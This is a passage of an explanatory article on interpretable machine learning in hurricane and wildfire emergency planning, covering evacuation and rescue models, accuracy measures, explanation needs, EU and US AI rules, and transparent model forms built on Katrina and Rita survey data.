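# Interpretable machine learning in emergency planning and its cost in predictive accuracy

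## What emergency planning models predict and what it means to understand one

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer derives from records of past cases. Many are too large for anyone to read, and interpretable machine learning is the practice of building models that a person can follow. Emergency planners use machine-learning models to estimate who will leave ahead of a hurricane or wildfire, where people will need rescue, and what the storm or fire will do. Errors in these estimates can kill people, so planners have good reason to want models they can check. The usual worry is that a model simple enough to check will predict less accurately than a more complicated one. Whether it does, and by how much, depends a good deal on the task.

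### Three decisions and the predictions behind them

A county official facing a hurricane has to decide whether to order an evacuation, for which zones and how early. Texas A&M University's *Research collaboration helps Gulf Coast communities plan for the unpredictable* (2026) describes how researchers prepare for this decision in Texas. They map where storm surge could reach, draw zones around those areas, count the households and vehicles inside, and run a traffic model over 88 scenarios to estimate clearance times (the hours it takes to get everyone out). The results go into HURREVAC, the software that officials consult during a storm. The process also depends on how many households will actually leave, which evacuation models try to predict because maps and vehicle counts can't show it.

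Once streets flood, responders have to predict which areas will need boats and helicopters to decide where to send them. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, calls overwhelmed the 911 centres in Texas, and officials pointed residents to social media. In *Human-Centered Machine Learning for Interpretable Disaster Response Strategies*, Leavitt (2025) trains a model on rescue requests from Harvey and notes that information is extremely limited in the first 24 to 48 hours after a disaster.

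Officials also have to decide when to warn, which depends on where the storm will land, how high the surge will rise, and which districts will lose power. Forecasts become more accurate as a storm approaches, but officials have less time to act on them. State officials hear of a possible disaster about 120 hours ahead, and evacuation plans typically start within 72 hours of landfall, according to *Hurricane Evacuation Laws in Eight Southern U.S. Coastal States*. They may have even less time than that. Brian Murray, deputy emergency management coordinator for Harris County, which includes Houston, told Public Health Watch in 2026 that planners who used to count on 120 hours are now working out how to manage in 60.

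### The Rita evacuation of 2005

Hurricane Rita came ashore near the Texas–Louisiana border on 24 September 2005, less than a month after Katrina flooded New Orleans. According to the Federal Highway Administration, 1.8 million Texans were under evacuation orders. More than that left, but the exact number is unknown. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Report* (Knabb, Brown and Rhome, 2006) cites media reports of possibly over two million evacuees in Texas. The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* gives more than three million for south and southeast Texas, and Public Health Watch gives more than 3.5 million. Researchers call departures from places under no order a shadow evacuation. The region had no evacuation zones at the time, so households from well inland filled the roads ahead of people from Galveston Island, and typical journeys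 took 18 to 24 hours.

Death counts for Hurricane Rita vary by source and by which deaths were included. Knabb and colleagues attribute seven deaths across all the affected states directly to the storm's forces, and list at least 55 indirect deaths in Texas, more than 20 of them in a bus accident that killed mostly elderly nursing-home evacuees. The Texas Tribune reports 139 deaths that the state linked to Rita, 73 of them before the hurricane reached Texas. The National Weather Service recorded 49 heat deaths in the Houston area, all connected with the evacuation. Public Health Watch reports 107 evacuation deaths and six Texans killed by the storm. The figures do not match, but every count that separates evacuation deaths from deaths caused by wind and water shows many more from the evacuation.

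People were still right to leave. In Cameron Parish, on the Louisiana coast, the surge reached perhaps 15 feet and destroyed almost every structure in Holly Beach, Cameron, Creole and Grand Chenier. Nobody died there because, according to Hakai Magazine's *How Hurricane Katrina Saved Cameron Parish*, everyone had left the coastal part of the parish by landfall. We can only guess how many would have drowned had they stayed, but Hurricane Sandy in 2012 gives some idea of the danger. *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy* reports that about half of that storm's drowning deaths occurred in flooded homes inside mandatory evacuation areas.

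Evacuating too many people can also leave too few of those at high risk safe. *What Improves Evacuations* (2023) notes that traffic jams before Rita, and before Hurricane Irma in Florida in 2017, led some high-risk residents to stay. In its simulation of Irma, traffic kept between 5 and 20 per cent of the Tampa Bay area from getting out. The effect can last for years. When Hurricane Ike threatened the same Texas coast in 2008, tens of thousands of residents refused orders to leave, many because they remembered Rita.

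### How a model learns from past disasters

Training begins with a table of past cases. Each row might be one household that answered a survey after a hurricane. The inputs are facts a planner could know beforehand, such as the distance to the coast or whether an evacuation order covered the address. The label is the outcome to predict, here whether the household left. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can. Analysts then try the model on test data, which are rows not used in training, such as a second group of households from the survey or, better, households from a different storm. This test matters because a sufficiently flexible model can match its training rows by memorising their chance details.

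A label often stands in for what planners care about. Leavitt's label records whether anyone in a census tract asked a volunteer rescue group for help, but people whose phones are dead may need rescue without asking for it.

Logistic regression, the traditional tool of evacuation research, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(household leaves) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ))

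The x's are the inputs and the β's are weights learned in training. In an invented example, the starting value β₀ is −1.0, and the model adds 1.5 if an order covers the address and 0.8 if the household lives in a mobile home. The total for a mobile-home household under an order is 1.3, which converts to a probability of 0.79. Without the order, the total is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45.

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, such as whether there is an evacuation order and, if so, whether the household has a car. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. Leavitt trained one kind of ensemble, a random forest, to identify tracts needing rescue. It has 105 trees, each up to 15 questions deep. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, and can contain millions of weights.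 *From Forecast to Action* (2025) uses deep learning, meaning a neural network with many layers, to forecast power outages during tropical cyclones.

Measuring how good any of these models is takes more than one number. Suppose a model scores five neighbourhoods for rescue need. The three that turn out to need rescue scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the two that do not scored 0.5 and 0.2. If the planner sends crews wherever the score is above 0.55, the neighbourhood that scored 0.3 gets no crew, which is a miss. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 removes the miss but sends a crew unnecessarily to the neighbourhood that scored 0.5, which is a false alarm. Accuracy, the share of neighbourhoods the model gets right, is four out of five in both cases, although few people would consider the two mistakes equally bad.

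AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen neighbourhood that needs rescue above a randomly chosen one that does not, so it does not depend on the cut-off. The example contains six such pairs, and the model orders five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With a good AUC, the planner still has to choose a cut-off, and that choice depends on how many wasted trips the county would accept to avoid one miss.

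### Why emergency data are difficult

Disasters are rare, so even a large dataset may cover only a few of them. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Dynamic Multi-Graph Fusion for Evacuation Traffic Prediction* (2026) uses many hours of traffic records, but they come from only 12 hurricanes that affected Florida between 2016 and 2024. All the households in one storm watch the same forecasts and hear the same officials, so data from a thousand of them are much less useful for predicting behavior in the next storm than data from a thousand independent cases.

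Much of the rest comes from surveys, which rely on people to remember what they did or guess what they would do. Washington State University's *Researchers work to improve wildfire evacuation planning* describes models that draw on more than 700 responses from California, Oregon and Colorado about how people might behave in a wildfire. Ji Yun Lee, one of the researchers, concluded that human behaviour "is really hard to predict and cannot be easily generalized". Location data from mobile phones don't depend on memory, but they show only where a phone went, so researchers have to infer its owner's reasons.

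Sometimes the data lack the information needed to predict an outcome, and a more complex model cannot make up for it. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) used household characteristics to predict whether people would leave early in a wildfire (within roughly 5 to 20 minutes) or late. XGBoost, a powerful tree ensemble, performed worst of the models compared, with an accuracy of 0.53 on this two-way choice. The same models predicted the means of transport with accuracies between 0.86 and 0.89, but high accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is common. If nine in ten households drive, a model that predicts driving for every household has an accuracy of 0.90.

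Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. Hurricanes Rita and Ike are a clear example. They threatened the same coast three years apart, but Rita came soon after Katrina, and by the time Ike came the region had also been through Rita. More than three million people fled Rita and more than 1.5 million fled Ike, according to the Texas Tribune. A model trained only on Rita would probably have overestimated how many people would evacuate for Ike.

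Shift across places can be just as bad. Liu and Mostafavi (2025), in *WildfireGenome*, trained random forests to sort small map cells into wildfire risk classes in seven counties of the western United States. Tested on unseen cells from the same county, the models reached accuracies between 0.755 and 0.878. They also carried over well between ecologically similar counties in Colorado. Between dissimilar counties, some did worse than chance. (The labels were a composite of seven federal risk indicators, so even the good results measure agreement with official indices. They do not show that the models predicted actual fires.)

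Testing a model on a whole event left out of its training data can reveal this weakness, which a test on random rows from the training event cannot. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025) trains on survey data from one wildfire and tests on another, using the 2019 Kincade Fire in California and the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado. The Florida traffic model was similarly tested on Hurricane Milton, a 2024 storm absent from its training data, and its reported accuracy was 95 per cent one hour ahead and 90 per cent up to six hours ahead. One storm is a small sample, but that result is better evidence of how the model will perform in the next hurricane than a much larger test on random hours from storms in its training data.

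### Two meanings of "interpretable"

An interpretable, or transparent, model has a form that lets a person follow how its inputs produce the prediction. The logistic regression above is an example, and so is a small decision tree. An opaque model, often called a black box, is either too complex to follow or kept secret by its owner, so even a two-input formula is opaque if a vendor refuses to publish it. Analysts can still use a separate method to explain an opaque model's predictions afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. The most common method in disaster research is SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the prediction.

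Disaster papers use "interpretable" both for models that people can read directly and for models whose predictions are explained afterwards by software, and a planner who reads only the abstract may not learn which is meant. In *Predicting Hurricane Evacuation Decisions with Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sun, Huang and Zhao (2023) use the word for a transparent model, a logistic regression with a few added thresholds, whose weights anyone can read. Liu and Mostafavi also call their framework interpretable, but its predictions come from random forests and are explained afterwards with SHAP and a set of plots. A rough test is whether the model can be understood without the explanation software. A patient person could still work out the logistic regression's prediction on paper and see why it came out as it did, but for the random forests would have only a large collection of decision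 trees to read.

The difference matters in practice because a post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation with its own assumptions, and it can misdescribe the model. People can read a transparent model directly, which avoids this problem, but they can still misinterpret it. For example, a large weight on car ownership means that households with cars evacuated more often in the training data, but it does not mean that lending cars to other households would get them to leave.

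### How much of a model a person can understand

Understanding also comes in degrees. Someone who understands a whole model can work out what it will predict for a new case and notice what is missing from it. The invented evacuation formula has two inputs and three numbers, so a county official could see at once that it doesn't account for whether a household has a way to leave.

Often a person needs to understand only one prediction, such as why one neighbourhood ranks above the next on a rescue list, which is easier than understanding the whole model. A decision tree with 500 endpoints is too large to keep in mind, but the path to any single endpoint may be only ten questions long. For an opaque model, SHAP offers a substitute for that path by estimating how much each input contributed to the prediction.

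People may also know how well a model has done in tests without knowing how it works. Emergency managers already use hurricane forecasts this way. Few could follow the physics, but the National Hurricane Center publishes its errors. From 1995 to 2004, its official Atlantic forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 138 nautical miles at 48 hours and 202 at 72. An official can plan around such figures, for instance by preparing a much longer stretch of coast than the storm will hit. Forecasters could calculate them because they had ten seasons of storms to check their forecasts against, and no model of evacuation behaviour has yet had a comparable test. But these averages describe ordinary storms, and forecasts for an unusual storm can be much less accurate. Rita's track forecasts beat the ten-year average at every range, but its 72-hour intensity forecasts were off by 29 knots,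 compared with a usual 18, and no official forecast anticipated its growth from a tropical storm to a Category 5 hurricane in less than 36 hours.

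## Deciding what must be explained, to whom and why

Evacuation and rescue models lack the long record of errors that hurricane forecasts have, so buyers often ask for a model that is "explainable". That word leaves open what must be explained and to whom. An analyst checking a rescue model before an emergency needs different information from a resident whose street got no rescue boat, and a duty officer may have only five minutes to read an explanation.

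### Who uses an explanation

*Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) classifies explanations in public services by who uses them and why. The people who build a model use explanations to find its mistakes. Senior officials use them to decide whether to adopt it. Front-line staff use them in individual cases to judge whether the model is right about someone and to choose what help to offer. People affected by a decision use them for recourse, which means finding out what would change the outcome. Researchers designed most explanation methods without a particular user in mind, so it is unclear how well the methods work for any of these people.

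The classification suits services that handle people one at a time. An evacuation order covers thousands of households, and an official has to defend it to all of them, so emergency planning needs a slightly different list. The times below are rough estimates for a hurricane.

| Reason for wanting an explanation | Who needs it | Time available | Closest use in Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
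| Finding faults before an event | Analysts, emergency managers, outside reviewers | Weeks or months | Finding mistakes; deciding on adoption |
| Noticing unfamiliar conditions | Duty analyst or officer | Minutes to hours | Judging a single prediction |
| Adding local knowledge | Duty officer, district staff | Minutes to hours | Judging a prediction; choosing the help |
| Justifying an order | Residents and press, later an inquiry | Hours, then months | None |
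| Contesting a decision | The person or neighbourhood affected | Minutes in a rescue, months for a grant | Recourse |

### Faults that a test cannot find

The best-known example comes from medicine, and emergency planning has none so well documented. Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records were correct, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved them. But a doctor who used such a model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. Testing the model on further records would not have exposed the problem, since those patients had received the same care. Caruana's group could see the asthma effect in a transparent model and correct it.

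A rescue model could easily go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its training label is whether anyone in a census tract asked for help online, and older people ask less often because fewer of them use social media. The model may learn that tracts with many residents over 75 rarely need boats. The test data undercount older people's needs in the same way, so the model's AUC could still be excellent. If the model is a short formula, people can see the negative weight on age, and anyone who has worked a flood would question it.

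Of the reasons in the table, this is the strongest one for using a transparent model, and there is plenty of time to act on it. But somebody has to look at the model and recognise the fault, and a wrong weight that seems sensible will probably survive the review. Analysts might also find the same fault in an opaque model by probing it, for example by changing one input and watching the prediction, but they would have to think of trying that.

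### What a duty officer can use

Once a storm is approaching, the officer on shift wants to know whether the model was trained on similar storms. Much of this check doesn't require a transparent model. For a neural network too, software can compare each input with its range in the training data and raise a warning if, say, the forecast surge is 18 feet and no surge in the training data exceeded 12 feet.

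The check fails when the unfamiliar condition is not among the inputs. Texans deciding whether to flee Hurricane Rita had just watched New Orleans flood. Their data would have looked ordinary in a model that used only distance to the coast, housing type and evacuation orders. With just a list of those inputs, an officer could have seen that recent disasters were missing and suspected that the estimate of departures was too low. A readable formula would also show how much the estimate depended on the evacuation order, which matters when people are leaving without one.

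Local knowledge is a stronger argument for transparency, but only for certain corrections. An error in the input data, for example, can be corrected even if the model is opaque. Take the invented evacuation formula from the previous section, which starts at −1.0 and adds 1.5 for an order and 0.8 for a mobile home. In a zone of 4,000 households under an order, 1,000 of them in mobile homes, it predicts that about 2,650 will leave. If the officer knows of a new park with another 400 mobile homes, someone can correct the count and run the model again, which raises the prediction to about 2,970.

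Now suppose the officer knows many residents of the park have no car. The formula has no input for cars, so the estimate should probably come down. But some of the households used to fit the mobile-home weight had no car, so the weight already reflects part of the effect, and the officer should make a smaller correction than they instinctively would. With an opaque model of forty inputs, the officer can't tell how far income, age and housing already act as proxies for car ownership, and may subtract the same people twice. Even with a transparent model, experiments are needed to test whether officers given an explanation correct the right predictions, because overriding a good one does harm.

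### Orders, inquiries and appeals

An official who tells people to leave their homes owes them a reason. That reason is normally the hazard, such as water that may reach ten feet on their street by Saturday night. Residents can weigh that without knowing how any model works. They have even less use for the behaviour model that helped set the timing of the evacuation, because a prediction that 62 per cent of their neighbours will leave is no reason for them to go.

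Investigators may later want to know why the order came when it did. They would need the model's version, its inputs and output at the time, and a record of what the official did with them. Repeating the calculation with a transparent model shows which facts determined the result, but an opaque model also requires a post-hoc explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can still help clinicians to justify decisions based partly on a model. The argument is reasonable for a doctor who can also cite an examination and a medical history. It is weaker where the model's ranking was the only ground for choosing one district over another, because the explanation may then give a reason the model did not use.

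A family stranded on a roof by a flood has no time to contest a model's ranking of rescues, and an explanation of the ranking won't help them. They need a phone number and a dispatcher who can overrule the ranking. Slower decisions, such as grants to raise houses above flood level or official risk ratings that affect insurance, leave time for a challenge. Applicants then need to see which facts about their property the model used, correct any that are wrong, and find out whether the correction changes the result. A published formula lets them do all of this without the agency's help.

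### What residents of Los Angeles County asked for

Few researchers have asked residents what they would want explained. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, did so for a proposed phone app that would estimate a property's wildfire risk from the resident's photographs and from satellite, weather and vegetation data. They surveyed 30 adults in Los Angeles County between December 2025 and March 2026, seven during a 90-minute online town hall and 23 after watching a recording of the presentations. The model had not been built yet, so participants saw eight mock-up screens with an invented score of 72 out of 100, labelled high risk, and a margin of ten points either way. One screen listed factors that contributed to the score, such as nearby shrubs, slope and roof material.

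Two-thirds of participants said they would be likely or very likely to use the app. Even with the list of contributing factors, participants asked what "72/100 High Risk" meant. They wanted the app to mark the parts of the photograph behind each risk and show how improvements would lower the score. SHAP provides roughly the same kind of list, so an agency that publishes only SHAP values would probably leave the same questions unanswered.

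In the town hall, participants also named local conditions that a photograph of one house could miss, including wind, oily eucalyptus trees, vacant lots and neighbours who don't clear their brush. In the survey, 76.7 per cent rated the proposed tool somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods, but in discussion participants linked its fairness to whether it accounted for these conditions.

Of the 28 people who answered a question about their concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security, 12 chose accuracy or uncertainty, and 11 chose how the app would use their photographs. One feared that the developers would sell the data to insurers, while others hoped that a good score would help them keep their insurance. Of the 29 people who named obstacles to acting on advice, 19 chose cost, 12 chose time, and 11 chose homeowners' association rules or other property restrictions. Only one doubted that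 the advice would reduce risk. Recourse is of little use to a tenant who learns that a new roof would lower the score, because tenants usually cannot replace the roof.

These findings come from 30 volunteers whom the researchers offered a $20 gift card. Three lived in Pasadena and none in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, although the January 2025 fires in and around those places prompted the study. Five in six had never had to evacuate because of a wildfire or suffered damage from one. The questions participants raised are useful, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for the county. Participants were also considering precautions they could take over months, and people with a fire nearby may want very different information.

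### London's case for tested accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should not demand explainable models as a rule. He accepts that explanation is a mark of expertise in some fields, such as structural engineering, where engineers can say why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors don't have such complete knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it helps. They could rely on both drugs because they had seen the results.

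Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never receive approval, although each had a theory behind it. London adds that experienced clinicians weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and history in ways they can't fully state, so replacing an opaque model with a doctor's judgement may only substitute another opaque process, and the model is easier to test.

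From this London concludes that the accuracy of a system, compared with the available alternatives, should come first. Where a less accurate model means more missed diagnoses, a general preference for simple models is, in London's phrase, a "lethal prejudice". Transferred to rescue work, the argument is easy to feel. If a transparent model misses eight in every hundred households that need help and an opaque one misses five, the county pays for readability with three households. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that there is generally such a gap, and without one the argument has no force.)

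London also reads the pneumonia case differently. The models correctly predicted who would die under normal hospital care, and the mistake would have been to use those predictions to answer a different question, who needed care. Interpretability may even encourage such mistakes, because people who can read a model's weights are tempted to treat them as causes and act on them. London wants regulators to approve each model for a specific task, test it on varied data, compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep auditing it in use.

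This is a demanding standard, and much of it would improve emergency planning whatever kind of model a county buys. The interpretation of the pneumonia case is less convincing, because someone had to notice that the models were built to address the wrong question, and people noticed by reading one of them. London also accepts that evidence of offsetting benefits could justify a simpler model, so the dispute is partly about what the evidence shows. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

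### How many outcomes a test needs

London's position depends on conditions that medicine often meets. Testing can replace understanding when there are many outcomes, they resemble the cases to come, and somebody records them. Doctors gave aspirin to enormous numbers of people and soon saw whether the pain went away. But Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* notes that governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of what their policies achieve.

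Suppose that a model has come through n storms without a serious failure. If its true failure rate per storm is p, and storms are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twelve storms, p is 0.22, so a model that has not failed in twelve storms could still have a failure rate of more than one storm in five. Reducing p to 0.05 takes 59 storms without a failure. The Florida traffic data described earlier cover twelve hurricanes in nine seasons, and at that rate 59 hurricanes would take over forty years.

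Surveying more households per storm helps surprisingly little. If a model's errors for two households in the same storm have a correlation of ρ, then n households, with m of them in each storm, are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With twelve storms, 500 households in each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 6,000 households are worth about 118. Surveying ten times as many would raise the figure to about 120.

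Decisions about when to warn come closest to meeting London's condition because they depend largely on forecasts of the storm itself. Forecasters issue a new Atlantic track forecast every six hours while a storm is active, and within days they can compare it with the storm's actual path. They can test AI weather models the same way, even though few officials could follow how those models work. Forecasts of power cuts, or of surge at one particular town, can be checked against far fewer comparable events.

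A model that ranks everyday 911 calls in a large city could build up a proper track record, because the call centre takes calls all day and soon hears from crews what they found. This would not be possible for flood rescue, where Leavitt's model had only one hurricane to learn from and its training label could miss people who never asked for help.

Evacuation orders fail the condition most clearly. Major evacuations are rare in any one county, and each changes how people respond to the next, as the evacuation for Hurricane Rita did before Hurricane Ike. The official's decision also changes the outcome being predicted, much as intensive care did for the asthma patients. People don't always agree on what counts as success, either. An order that prevents drownings may cause deaths on the roads, so whoever designs a test has to decide how much weight to give each.

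If there are too few outcomes to test an opaque model, there are also too few to test a transparent one. The surgeons who removed too much tissue had an explanation that made sense to them, and a readable formula can likewise be persuasive but wrong. With a readable formula, though, officials can check the model against knowledge from outside its training data, such as the capacity of a road or the number of residents who can't drive. This is often the best check available for an evacuation model, but officials should still treat its predictions as uncertain.

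### European law in December 2026

The European Union's 2024 AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders such as police, firefighters and medical aid, set priorities among dispatches, or triage emergency patients.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires a model that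 a person can follow from input to output, so an opaque model with good instructions and adequate post-hoc explanations could probably comply.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Agencies with older systems may have longer. In May 2026, before lawmakers adopted the amendments, datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gave 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

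According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter and does not affect obligations the amendments do not address. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a later chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes a system high-risk is in the postponed part, so it is doubtful that anyone could use the right before that rule takes effect.

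Whether an evacuation forecast counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a forecasting system is high-risk only if its developer specifically intends it to decide when or where to send first responders. The guidelines exclude models that identify flood-prone areas or predict the spread of a wildfire. On this reading, they also exclude a model that estimates how many households will leave, as long as officials use it only to decide on an evacuation order. If the developer also intends it to decide where to send rescue crews or evacuation teams, it is probably high-risk, because the Commission suggests that first responders may include organisations that carry out search, rescue and evacuations.

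Adding a human who approves each decision does not remove a system from the high-risk list, though it can help a developer claim an exemption for preparatory work. The Commission's examples treat a wildfire system as high-risk if it clearly recommends how to allocate staff, even though people make the final decision. They exempt a system that interprets fire or flood risk in advance to help position firefighters, where analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. Vendors could describe much the same software either way. The exemption is also unavailable to systems that profile individuals, which could include a model that scores named households on how likely they are to leave.

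The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* describes it as non-binding and gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version, so a buyer should not treat these examples as settled.

### US federal rules

The main US federal rules on government use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include safety-critical functions of emergency services, but an agency can document why a particular system does not meet the definition.

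Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place. They must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum does not require a transparent model. An agency without access to a vendor's code or data may test the system by submitting queries and observing the answers, which is close to London's approach.

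The memorandum binds federal agencies but not the states and counties that order evacuations. If the Federal Emergency Management Agency used a model to decide where to send search teams, it would have to consider these safeguards. A Texas county that bought the same model with its own money would not, so any duty to explain the model would have to come from state law or the county's contract.

### A requirement for one evacuation decision

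Suppose a coastal county must decide, 72 hours before landfall, whether to order everyone out of a zone of 4,000 households. It wants a model to estimate how many will leave, because that number determines how long the roads will take to clear. Its contract might read as follows.

1. The model estimates departures from each zone, with and without an order. The county will not use it to send or rank rescue crews.
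2. Before hurricane season, an analyst who did not build the model reproduces its predictions for three zones from the printed weights. Two emergency managers who know those zones review every weight, and the builder must account for any that they question.
3. During a storm, the duty officer sees one page, readable in five minutes. It gives the estimate and its likely error, the inputs, a warning for any input outside the range of the training data, and a list of what the model leaves out.
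4. The officer may change the estimate, and records the size of the change and the reason in one line.
5. The public order cites the forecast surge and the zone map. The county keeps the model's version, inputs and output for any later inquiry.
6. Within 90 days of the storm, the county compares the model's estimate and the officer's revised figure with traffic counts and a household survey.
7. A bidder may offer an opaque model, with a documented substitute for the check of weights in clause 2. It must beat the transparent model on whole storms that neither used in training, by a margin that the county fixes before seeing the results.

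The last clause allows for London's argument, since a model that predicts departures much better could save lives. But with perhaps a dozen storms to test on, a bidder would need a large and consistent advantage to prove its model was better, so the county will probably start with a short formula.

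## Building a transparent model: a worked hurricane evacuation example

A county that decides to start with a short formula still has to choose what kind. The common forms differ in how closely they can fit the data and in what a reviewer can check by reading them. One published model of the evacuations from Katrina and Rita is a useful test of how much a reviewer can check this way, because the paper gives enough detail for an outsider to examine the model's parts.

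### Four forms that a planner can read

The weights in a logistic regression are easiest to read as effects on the odds, meaning the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying. Adding β to the total multiplies the odds by e^β. In the invented formula used earlier, an evacuation order adds 1.5, so it multiplies the odds by about 4.5, whatever else is true of the household. A planner can check that each weight has a sensible sign and size, and that nothing important is missing. The weakness is that each extra unit of an input adds the same amount, so a second car counts as much as the first, even though the first makes leaving possible.

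Point-scoring rules replace the weights with small whole numbers that an officer can add up without a computer. Suppose an order scores two points and a mobile home one, and the total score s gives

P(household leaves) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−1.0 + 0.75s))

Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then correspond to probabilities of 0.27, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.78. The original weights give 0.27, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.79, so rounding costs almost nothing here. With many inputs it can cost more. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, mention two methods, SLIM and RiskSLIM, that learn whole-number scores from the data. RiskSLIM searches for the points that minimise

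(average prediction error) + C × (number of inputs that score points)

where a larger C gives a shorter rule. Points make trade-offs easy to question. In the example, a house under an order outranks a mobile home without one, and an emergency manager who has seen several storms can say whether that is right.

The usual way to train a decision tree is to pick the best first question, then the best follow-up, and never go back. An optimized tree comes from a search over whole trees for the one that minimises

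(share of households predicted wrongly) + λ × (number of endpoints)

If λ is 0.02, an extra endpoint is kept only if it corrects the predictions for more than two households in every hundred. A tree that splits households by whether they are under an order, and then splits those under an order by whether they have a car, has three endpoints. If it gets 13 per cent of households wrong, it scores 0.13 + (3 × 0.02) = 0.19. A tree with four endpoints that gets 12 per cent wrong scores 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, so the search keeps the smaller tree. A planner can follow each path and check how many past households ended up there. If only nine households under an order had no car, the prediction for that group deserves little trust.

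A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve in place of a single weight. With two-input terms, Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes the general form as a sum, which for evacuation becomes

log-odds of leaving = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Logistic regression converts the log-odds, which are the total of the model's terms, into a probability. Each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of inputs. Suppose β₀ is 0.2, the distance curve gives +0.9 at two miles from the coast, and the age curve gives −0.5 at age 80. The total is 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. If the map for distance and age subtracts 0.4 for very old people close to the water, the total falls to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55.

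Explainable boosting machines are a popular way to learn these curves. They add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Because each tree uses only one input, or one pair, all the trees for distance combine into a single curve. A planner can plot it and check whether the chance of leaving falls steadily with distance from the coast. A bump in the curve at 17 miles may reflect only one unusual neighbourhood.

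There may be many plots to check, since 13 inputs allow 78 two-input maps. Koike also argues that the curves and maps these methods learn are often too irregular for a practitioner to compare with what is known about the subject. Koike therefore restricts every map to a single smooth hill or valley. Zhao and Welsch go further and, for yes-or-no outcomes, allow each numerical input at most one low cut-off and one high one. Both approaches give up some flexibility so that a person can realistically review the model.

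### From a mail survey to an equation

Sun, Huang and Zhao (2024), in *Predicting Hurricane Evacuation Decisions with Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, chose a model between logistic regression and a GAM. They kept the weights of logistic regression but let a weight change once an input passes a threshold. Their 2023 preprint describes the same model and gives its numbers to more decimal places, which is useful here.

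The data came from Texas A&M University's Hazard Reduction and Recovery Center, which mailed questionnaires to 800 households in two Louisiana parishes after Katrina and to 2,800 in seven Texas counties after Rita. It received 1,277 usable replies, 270 about Katrina and 1,007 about Rita. Of these households, 1,059 had left and 218 had stayed.

That is an evacuation rate of 83 per cent, but it is not the rate for the region. *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) explains that the center wanted about 200 replies from each county, whatever its size. Harris County, with 3.4 million people, supplied 127 replies, and Newton County, with 15,000, supplied 125. Any county that used the model would have to reset the starting value.

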